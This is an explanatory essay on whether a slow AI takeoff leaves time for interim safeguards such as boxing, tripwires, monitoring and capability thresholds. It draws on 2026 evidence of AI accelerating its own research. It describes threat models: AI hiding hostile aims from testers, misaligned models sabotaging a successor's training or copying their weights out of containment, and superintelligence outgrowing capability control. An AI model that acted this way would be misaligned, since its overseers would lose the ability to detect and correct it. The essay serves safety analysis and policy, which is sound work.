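# Interim safeguards for AI short of superintelligence: whether a slow takeoff leaves room for them, and why developers would adopt them

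## What interim safeguards are, and the argument that a slow takeoff leaves room for them

Interim safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a powerful AI system before anyone has fully solved the problem of giving it the right aims. AI developers already use some of them, such as filters on what users may ask, limits on who gets access, security around the files that make up a model, and monitoring of what the model does. One view in AI safety holds that such measures could get the world safely through the period in which AI grows from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, as long as the growth is gradual. The view is attractive because it relies mostly on engineering that people more or less know how to do, but it depends on several things being true at once.

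The far end of that growth is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. A sub-superintelligent system falls short of this but can do serious harm or outperform experts in some fields. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, might make it quick. Frontier developers, the organisations that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, would make many of the decisions during a takeoff.

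Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers can do this imperfectly with current models. Advanced alignment means methods that would still work on a superintelligence, which might outwit the people checking it. An interim safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a system short of superintelligence without requiring advanced alignment.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. The developer can place a smaller program between the user and the model to scan each question and answer and block those about chemical weapons. This filter works whether or not the model would have given the recipe, but it fails if a user disguises the question well enough, or obtains the model and runs it without the filter. The developer could instead try to align the model, which means training it to refuse such requests in any wording and any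 setting because making weapons conflicts with the aims it acquired in training. That alignment would still be there if someone ran the model without the filter.

In practice, the category of interim safeguards has no sharp boundary. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests counts as one if it works well enough on a model of limited ability, even if nobody would trust it on a superintelligence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan to train a model to behave well, then add access controls and monitoring to keep the damage small if the training has failed.

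### Two senses of "slow"

A slow takeoff can mean a continuous one, in which each system is only somewhat more able than the one before, or a long one, in which years pass between human-level AI and superintelligence. People often conflate the two, but a takeoff can easily be one without the other. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but which nobody would want to ski down. He was discussing a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The takeoff in this forecast is continuous but lasts only about four years. A takeoff could conceivably also be long but discontinuous,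 with a decade of little change before one new idea yields a far more able system in a single step.

The term "slow takeoff" has caused enough confusion that a contributor to the online discussion *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* prefers to speak of "long duration" and "short duration". The contributor also suggests measuring the time from AI that can triple the labour going into research to AI that makes the best human scientists obsolete. That period could be very short even in a perfectly smooth takeoff.

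*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI at or above human level in a wide variety of domains) describes a separate set of benefits for each sense of slow takeoff. A long takeoff gives society a chance to work out how to respond, and to coordinate once the danger is clearer. A continuous takeoff prevents capability from leaping past existing safety measures and governance. A takeoff that is slow in both senses passes through many intermediate systems and lasts long enough for people to respond between them.

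### The argument in five conditions

Spelled out, the case for relying on interim safeguards looks like this:

1. Warning. Dangerous abilities show in systems that are not yet superintelligent.
2. Time. The interval that follows is long enough for people to build and install safeguards.
3. Sufficiency. The safeguards hold without advanced alignment.
4. Coverage. Every developer who matters adopts them, or others contain those who do not.
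5. Use. The time gained produces alignment methods for the next level of capability.
6. Therefore the world can enter a slow takeoff without advanced alignment and still come through it safely.

The doubts attach to the premises, and each of them fails in its own way.

Developers act on warning signs by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. A company might decide to add controls before putting on general sale any model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. If capability grows continuously, some system should cross that threshold while it is still well short of superintelligence. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* says that, on the continuous view, serious problems, possibly grave enough to threaten human existence, will appear before the period in which people expect a fast takeoff. If ability instead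 jumps past the threshold in one step, the warning fails, and the first dangerous system runs with protections meant for a harmless one. Warning can also fail if systems deceive people. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a long dispute between the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, includes Yudkowsky's objection that a superintelligent AI with hostile aims can lie about them. If weaker systems can lie too, people will learn the wrong lesson from the intermediate models, even though those models exist as the argument requires.

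A warning does little good if nobody can act on it before the next system arrives. In the same account, Yudkowsky grants that AI might be able to drive cars a few years before it destroys the world, but replies that lobbying a government to allow the cars on the road would take longer than that. This is a stronger argument against safeguards that require legislation than against those a company can install on its own.

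A slow start also doesn't guarantee time for safeguards. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, warn that a takeoff may be soft for ten years or so and then turn hard. One of their reasons is that research could speed up sharply as AI takes over the last parts of the work. Let *h* be the share of AI research that still needs human insight, and suppose that AI does the rest in almost no time. Research then runs at most 1/*h* times as fast as it did with humans alone. That limit is only double the original pace when *h* is one half, but a hundred times the original pace when *h* is one hundredth. People who judged the remaining time by the early speedup would badly overestimate it.

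To be sufficient, a safeguard only has to hold against the system it surrounds and the people likely to misuse that system, not against every conceivable mind. Developers can argue that it does in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The easiest safety case is inability, meaning that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues expected in 2025 that this kind of case might soon stop applying to misalignment, after which developers have to show that the safeguards themselves work. If the safeguards fail, the harm happens despite them. They may even have made it more likely, because a company that would have held back an unprotected model may release it with weak protection. Sotala and Yampolskiy feared that research teams would run elementary confinement procedures and think they had done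 their duty.

Whether safeguards cover enough systems depends on other developers and on anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has the weights can alter the model or run it without the developer's filter. A thief who takes them therefore escapes much of what the developer installed, and so does anyone who uses an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Careful companies also cannot make up for careless ones because, as Shah and colleagues note, an adversary who meets good safeguards at one developer can switch to a less secure system from another. Sotala and Yampolskiy say that safeguards would have to cover most AGIs, or perhaps "nearly all" of them, and that this would be hard to achieve because an AI under external constraint is less useful to its owner than a free one. One way around this is a competitor-contingent commitment,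 a promise to apply safeguards that binds only if rivals do likewise or are far behind. It protects the company that makes it from rivals who cut corners, but it also lapses when a close rival does so.

Even if all of that goes well, the safeguards only provide a delay, since few people expect today's kind of safeguard to hold a superintelligence. Alignment research has to succeed during that delay. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* describes the hoped-for mechanism as bootstrapping, in which developers use one generation of models to help make the next one safe, such as using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. This works best when successive generations are close in capability, so a continuous takeoff helps even if timelines are short. But no length of takeoff is enough by itself. If takeoff lasts *N* years and the research takes *N* + 1, the attempt fails however large *N* is. The research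 also has to succeed again for each new level of capability.

Requiring all five conditions to hold is demanding. If each had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, all five would hold about a third of the time. But they are not independent, and a slow takeoff does not help them equally. Continuity mostly supports warning and use, length supports time, and neither has much to do with sufficiency. A long takeoff may well weaken coverage, because it gives more organisations time to catch up. Sotala and Yampolskiy likewise noted that a soft takeoff could leave many AGIs spread through the economy and harder to contain, and that competition among them might favour those least burdened with goals such as respect for human values.

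### Where the idea comes from

The idea of interim safeguards is older than the chatbots to which people now apply it. Sotala and Yampolskiy released the first version of *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* in July 2013, sorting proposals into action by society, external constraints on an AI, and designs meant to make it safe internally. In the journal version, they wrote that the consensus seemed to be that external constraints "might buy time when dealing with less advanced AGIs" but were useless against truly superintelligent ones, which is close to the whole idea of an interim safeguard. These constraints included confining the AI, wiping its memory between jobs, slipping in questions whose answers the testers already know, and setting out bait that a well-behaved system would not touch. They defined a hard takeoff as one in which an AGI takes effective control of the world within a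 few years or less, so a four-year takeoff like Davidson's, which Alexander had earlier called slow, would be close to hard by their definition.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew the scale differently again. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff in Bostrom's sense takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom modelled the speed with a simple ratio:

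rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise once AI reached human level, first because the achievement would attract investment and then because the AI would contribute to its own improvement. He thought recalcitrance would probably fall. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, without ruling out a slow one. The notes describe this argument as unconvincing, and much of the later literature on takeoff disputes it.

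Bostrom also called these safeguards capability control, which means limiting what an AI can do, as opposed to motivation selection, which means shaping what it aims at. *Superintelligence 13*, another set of notes from the same group, lists the methods. "Boxing" reduces the AI's contact with the world, "stunting" limits its faculties or its information, "tripwires" shut it down if it crosses some boundary in a test, and incentives make it worthwhile for the AI to cooperate. Writing in 2014 for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, John Danaher stressed Bostrom's point that people must have whichever approach they choose working before the AI is superintelligent, because afterwards the AI could hold a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence 13* also warns that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to delay a superintelligence, while some less careful group builds an unconstrained one that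 overtakes it. On that view, capability control is like slowing down AI research, in that it helps in the short term while people look for something better.

Bostrom's framework gave no reason to expect a long stretch of dangerous but manageable systems. Christiano offered one in the essay "Takeoff Speeds" (2018), arguing that a worse version of a technology tends to come first because it is easier to build, and that a worse version of AGI would already have very large effects. Christiano therefore expected the economy to double over some four-year interval before it doubled over any one-year interval, a test that became the usual definition of slow takeoff. (These doubling times correspond to annual growth of about 19% and 100%.) One of the essay's headings is "Slower takeoff means faster progress", because if weak systems matter a great deal, the world changes sooner, and superintelligence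 arrives in a world that AI has already transformed. Christiano thought the disagreement was mainly about what happens before superintelligence, not after it. The argument relies on the history of other technologies and admits one large exception, nuclear weapons, which were not preceded by a weaker version with comparable effect.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, later worked out what this would mean for people in the field. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does today, so the few people who already worry about it must do most of the work. In a slow takeoff, many parts of the alignment problem appear early as faults in commercial products, and industry assigns many people to fix them, so specialists should look for the parts that industry will neglect. Some who replied to Shlegeris doubted that the danger would become so obvious. Companies fix the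 faults that customers notice, and repeated fixes can leave a product with only the faults that nobody notices. This is a real problem for the warning condition, and a more gradual takeoff would not lessen it.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats controlling a system's capabilities as a route to safety, alongside controlling its objectives. A system may be safe because of what it cannot do. This approach has a commercial weakness, because buyers generally want systems that can do more.

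### Approximate continuity

By 2025 a version of the argument had become a working assumption at a frontier developer. Shah and colleagues call it approximate continuity, the assumption that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. This covers only one of the two senses of "slow", since they explicitly assume nothing about the rate of progress in calendar time.

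If capability grows in small steps, a developer does not yet need protections that would work on an arbitrarily powerful system. It can extrapolate the trends, prepare for what might plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, and test its methods on each new model. Google DeepMind's plan therefore focuses on an AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. Developers still cannot wait for harm before responding. Google DeepMind would, for example, tighten its detection of misuse as models get better at hacking, and harden the closed environments in which models run before any model can copy its own weights out of them.

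This plan can tolerate some sudden gains in capability, but they must not be so large that a model goes from hopeless at a task to reliable in one step. They must be rare enough for the company to make a crash effort in response to each. They must also be narrow, because a model that improves at only one thing will usually be held back by other weaknesses on complicated real tasks. The less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margin has to be, and past some point it becomes too expensive for anyone.

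Shah and colleagues support the assumption partly with history, in which large jumps have been rare in technologies that many people are trying hard to improve, and partly with tests of language models. Researchers have predicted a model's average score on broad sets of tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Scores on single tasks are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which scores went from chance to above 90%. They describe two, a set of arithmetic word problems and a test chosen to trip models up. Each involved roughly ten times the training computation or more, a bigger increase than developers usually make between models.

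This is fair evidence that enlarging a model seldom produces a sudden jump in capability, but it is weaker evidence about other sources of improvement. Many of the studies vary the scale of training but not the software through which the model works, and Shah and colleagues concede that better software and cheap extra training might show larger jumps. They single out the case where outsiders discover a technique that makes an already released model much more capable, giving users everywhere abilities that no one had tested for safety. A wholly new way of building AI could also break the pattern, and they say they would have to rethink their approach if one appeared.

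The largest gap is between progress that is smooth relative to inputs and progress that is smooth over time. Research effort is one of the inputs, and it may itself rise sharply once AI systems can do expert-level machine learning research. Capability would then jump from one month to the next while still rising smoothly with effort. Shah and colleagues accept this possibility and answer that AI will have to take over much of the safety planning and monitoring too, so that the labour spent on preparation grows along with that spent on progress. A developer that relies on approximate continuity to defer the hard problems is therefore also betting that its safety work can accelerate as fast as its research does.

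## Estimating how much time a slow takeoff gives

A slow takeoff leaves room for safeguards if the time between the first seriously dangerous system and superintelligence is longer than the time people need to design, build and install the safeguards. Nobody can observe the first interval in advance, but a rough estimate requires only the capability gap between the two systems and the speed at which developers are closing it.

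Take a distance of four years of progress at today's rate. At a constant rate developers cover it in four years, and at double the rate in two. The rate may also keep rising, because AI increasingly helps with AI research. If it doubles every six months, then after *t* years it is 4^t times today's rate, and the progress made by then is the area under that curve. Setting the area equal to four gives

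(4^t − 1) / ln 4 = 4

and *t* comes out at about 1.36 years, or sixteen months. The first half of the distance takes eleven and a half of those months. A government that began to act at the halfway mark would therefore have less than five months left.

| How the rate of progress changes | Time to cover four years of progress | Time to cover eight |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 4 years | 8 years |
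| Doubles at once, then stays constant | 2 years | 4 years |
| Doubles every year | 1.92 years | 2.71 years |
| Doubles every six months | 1.36 years | 1.80 years |
| Doubles with each year's worth of progress | 1.35 years | 1.44 years |

The four-year figure is arbitrary, but changing it affects the answer less than one might think. If the rate doubles every six months, doubling the distance adds only about five months. In the last row, growth is hyperbolic. Progress itself raises the rate, and the total time never exceeds about 1.44 years, however far away superintelligence is. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of the route from human-level AI to superintelligence, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider such growth possible but call it a strong assumption that it would last. In real systems, friction usually slows growth eventually, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody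 knows at what point this would begin for automated AI research.

### What counts as double the rate

Genewein and colleagues measure a "year of progress" in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently software uses it. They estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms let software do three times as much with the same computing power. The product is about 11, which they round down to tenfold a year. A four-year gap would then be a ten-thousandfold difference in effective compute.

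Anthropic applies the same logic in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which includes a test for whether AI is speeding up its own development. The policy defines "double the rate of progress" as two years of baseline progress in one year. Suppose that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined 9-fold scale-up. Doubling the rate then means an 81-fold scale-up in a year, because two years of growth multiply. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic therefore distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity, which may speed up progress by much less.

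The test has two conditions, and meeting both is one way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research. First, the company must observe or expect a rate that is double both the rate it would otherwise predict and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Second, automation, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.

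### How fast AI is speeding up its own development

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about 12 hours in early 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so reaching year-long tasks would take between seven and eight more doublings, or about two and a half years at the newer pace and more than four at the older one.

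People disagree about what task length should be the endpoint for this measure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called the automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In April, Kokotajlo cut the task length required for this milestone from three years to one because a new model had impressed him so much (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were warning in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite length would be enough.

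Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argued in the *Notes* of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that under standard economic assumptions the increase implies an individual researcher is more than twice as productive. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was a fourfold increase in output, and Anthropic expected the truth to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier survey of this kind, partly because of its small sample and framing, and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers.

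Direct tests show more clearly which parts of the work AI can do. Models became good at running experiments well before they could replace the person deciding which ones to run. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. To test their judgment about what to do next, Anthropic had its models suggest the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. A separate model acting as judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

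Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they do not translate directly into a rate of progress.

The most useful evidence on the rate of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company examining internal data and interviewing researchers, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the speedup was 1.9-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident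 that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it.

The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot resolve these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redacted details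 were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

These uncertainties matter because the threshold in Anthropic's test is a rate of two. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that the company appears to have crossed its threshold already. Estimates of the time left depend much less on whether the true rate is 1.8 or 2.1 than on whether it is still rising, which one year of accelerated data cannot establish. Epoch AI, a research group, found an earlier acceleration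 around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering. A change of method can therefore raise the rate once without starting a series of doublings.

### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project assumes in its latest forecast that the speedup will continue. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By their definition, it arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

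They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research judgement gives the second half of 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their more elaborate model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. But less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model gave the speedup implied by METR's report less than a 4% chance. A model that so badly underestimated the current speedup is a doubtful guide to the next year, even after this correction. METR's report was also the largest single influence on the forecast, so the two are not independent evidence.

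The group's forecast dates have moved a great deal. 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* reports that the group's December 2025 model put superintelligence in July 2034, partly because of shortages of power, data centres and chips. Other forecasters are more cautious about 2027 but do not expect much more time. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. It also says that Paul Christiano, whose essay gave slow takeoff its usual definition, now expects very rapid progress very soon and wants a pause until alignment and security improve. A simple model that Kwa described in February 2026, before most of the evidence of acceleration, predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

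For safeguards, the time between AI milestones matters more than their dates. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in around a year if software improvements alone can keep driving further improvements. In 2023, Davidson had forecast about four years for a comparable stretch. If the new estimate is right, a later start would give people longer to prepare but would not lengthen the takeoff.

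### What could slow it down

Limits on computing power are the most obvious thing that could slow progress. Spending on hardware cannot grow 2.5-fold a year forever. If it stopped growing while chips and algorithms improved at their usual rates, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of about 11-fold, and four years of progress would take nearly six and a half. It might take longer still, since researchers need chips to test new algorithms. Anthropic lists energy, chip manufacturing and the electricity grid among the things that could stall progress, though it considers a stall unlikely. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the coming twelve months, but Infobae notes that METR changed its view several times during the assessment and has little confidence in the conclusion.

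Human work can also become the bottleneck, as in the earlier calculation, where the share of research that isn't automated limits the speedup. Anthropic has found that its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. It responded with an automated reviewer, which in a retrospective test would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its main website. Such bottlenecks slow a company down, but the pressure to remove them also leads people to automate some of the checking that safeguards rely on.

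Another argument for a slow takeoff is that AI will take time to spread. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology". Genewein and colleagues summarise this as the possibility that AI changes the world about as much as the internet or smartphones did, slowly enough for societies to adapt. A hospital or a bank may well take years to reorganise around a new system. But a takeoff driven by AI research needs only a few companies to adopt AI quickly, and those companies build it and already use it for most of their code. Slow diffusion would therefore give the wider economy more time, but it would not necessarily slow AI development at those companies.

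Slow diffusion can also hold back defence. Anthropic says that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and that the hard part then was patching them. Defenders have to get the repair into every organisation that runs the faulty software, while an attacker needs only one good tool. Slow diffusion does at least limit how many important systems an unreliable AI can access.

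### Comparing the window with the time safeguards take

There is little data on how long safeguards take, but Anthropic provides one case. It published its first scaling policy in September 2023, with stronger protections planned for more dangerous models. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger those protections in May 2025, twenty months later. Twenty months fits within a four-year window and just within a two-year one, but not within sixteen months. This is an imperfect measure of building time, because Anthropic was waiting for a model to become dangerous and might have moved faster under pressure. On the other hand, it had promised in 2023 to define the next level of safeguards, including tests for warning signs, before reaching this one. Obsolete found no such tests when Anthropic reached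 this level, and Anthropic replied that it had since revised its policy.

International safeguards take much longer. Anthropic wants developers to have the option of a pause that each could verify, and cites arms-control treaties as a precedent, but it notes that those took decades to build, and no row of the table shows that much time available. Measures that one company can install have a fair chance of being ready in time. A new treaty would have to use existing institutions or be started well before the danger is clear.

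The window may also have opened already. If a model that might help novices make biological weapons counts as the first seriously dangerous system, the window opened in May 2025. Suppose it would last four years at the old rate of progress, and that progress is 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 onward, using METR's figure. By October 2026 developers would have made about two years and four months' worth of that progress, and the rest would take less than eleven months at the faster rate. The four years are only an assumption, but the arithmetic shows why planning should start from the first dangerous system and not from the present day.

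### Whether slower is safer

Some people who want a slow takeoff, which could give more time for safeguards, also want human-level AI to arrive soon. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has defended this combination. A late arrival with an equally slow takeoff would be better still, but defenders of this view doubt that it is possible. They argue that only a few companies are at the frontier now and most of them take the dangers seriously, so these companies could agree to slow down at the critical point. Waiting lets more companies reach the frontier. It may also create a compute overhang, a stock of chips that a new method could suddenly put to use, causing a jump in capability. Defenders also argue that a year with powerful systems is more useful than a year before them, because researchers can run experiments on the systems themselves and governments usually respond to problems they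 can see.

The point about timing is sound, because much of what people know about safeguards comes from trying them on working models. The overhang is also real, but its size depends on which activities stop. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, if developers stopped training and algorithmic research for a year but kept buying chips as usual, available computing power would grow 3.75-fold. They could then recover slightly more than half of a normal year's progress in one step. If spending on chips also stopped growing, they would recover only about a sixth.

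But using up the chips early does not guarantee a slow takeoff. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI working on AI, and hurrying makes those AI assistants arrive sooner. Nobody can just choose the safe combination, because the speed of takeoff depends largely on how much AI helps to improve itself. The argument for haste is strongest if a shortage of chips would slow the later stages, which now looks less likely than it did a few years ago, given the evidence from Anthropic.

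A slow takeoff also has dangers. As AI becomes more profitable and cheaper to build, staff leave to found new companies and followers catch up, so more developers have to sign any agreement. Customers and governments come to depend on AI and become less willing to turn it off. Each year without a catastrophe makes the warnings sound more alarmist, even if the systems are getting more dangerous. People may watch an AI closely while they see it as a strange and powerful opponent, then stop checking it once they see it as a familiar tool.

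Small steps can also escape the scrutiny that a single large one would attract. Physicists checked whether the first nuclear test could ignite the atmosphere before they ran it, but a series of slightly better models has no such obvious moment for a check. If each of twenty releases carried an independent 2% risk of disaster, the total risk would be about one in three, though no single release would look alarming. Outsiders also see larger steps than developers take, so a takeoff that is continuous inside a laboratory can still surprise everyone else. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

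These objections show that the extra time can be wasted, but not that a faster takeoff would be safer. A fast takeoff carries most of the same risks and leaves less opportunity to notice and correct mistakes. The most serious drawback of delay is that it allows more developers to enter the field, since safeguards have to cover nearly all of them. The argument for acting while the field is small has some support. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the idea, according to The Indian Express. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had made a similar appeal days earlier. But METR's estimate of doubled progress describes Anthropic a month after Amodei's call, so having few developers had not yet produced a slower takeoff.

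## Deciding which abilities call for safeguards

If a takeoff leaves only a year or two to build safeguards, a developer has to decide beforehand which abilities would call for them, and then watch for those abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published policies for doing this, and the first shared element it lists is capability thresholds.

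### From a feared harm to a threshold

A developer begins with a specific harm, because it can't test for one as vague as "AI helps terrorists". In version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic names, among other harms, a new chemical or biological weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. It describes the weapon's makers as a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. In Anthropic's view, such a team mainly lacks one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could take a new agent from design to release. A model crosses the threshold when it can stand in for that specialist.

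Anthropic sets a second, lower threshold for known weapons. The worry there is users with only a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, who could get what they lack from a much less capable model.

This method depends on guessing correctly what stops these teams. If the main obstacle is getting materials, a threshold based on expertise will trigger too early. If expertise matters less than practice in a laboratory, the tests may measure the wrong thing. The comparison also needs a fixed starting point, because small increases in risk compound across models. Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. If each of ten successive models makes an attack 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the one before, each looks tolerable compared with its predecessor, but together they multiply the chance almost fourteenfold.

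A single threshold can require many tests, as OpenAI's work on its model GPT-6 Astra shows. In *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking in either of two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into its training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Experts proved the ability outright by setting Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI based its verdict on all of this evidence rather than on a cutoff for any single score.

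The last step is to leave a margin, since a model can become dangerous between one test and the next. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and the danger level. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because its methods could not predict a buffer with any confidence, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It also relaxed the testing interval from three months to six months' worth of improvements, or a fourfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven months, and at double that rate it takes about three and a half.

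### Where three developers draw the lines

The current policies of the three companies cover different harms.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds, for known and for new weapons | High and Critical | Critical level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None | Under study, no threshold | Critical level |
| Hacking | None | High and Critical | Critical level |
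| Automated AI research | One threshold | High and Critical | Critical level |
| Sabotage by misaligned AI | One threshold | Related abilities under study, no threshold | Critical level |
| Manipulation of people | None | Handled outside the framework | Critical level |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to create new ones. OpenAI stopped distinguishing between "low" and "medium" levels in 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

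Google DeepMind has since moved the other way by adding a tier below its critical capability levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could enable severe harm. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks* lists the areas in which the company sets these critical levels. In April 2026 the company added the lower tier, called tracked capability levels, in some of these areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that tracked levels trigger assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk is significant but not yet critical. The lower tier serves as a margin, with the advantage that nobody needs to forecast exactly when a model will reach the critical level.

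Unlike the other thresholds, Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do. It applies to systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately able to act on their own and conceal what they do. Such a system could, for instance, tamper with the training of its successor. A company could therefore cross this threshold without training anything new, by giving an existing model more access, and tests run before release would not catch the change.

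### One ability over eight months

Hacking shows how quickly a model can go from failing a test to passing it every time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small company with weak defences. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No one was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

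An attacker who succeeds three times in ten has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, if the attempts are independent. If safeguards were required only once success was reliable, they would come too late to stop any attacker who can keep trying after a failure, although in a defended network each failure might alert somebody.

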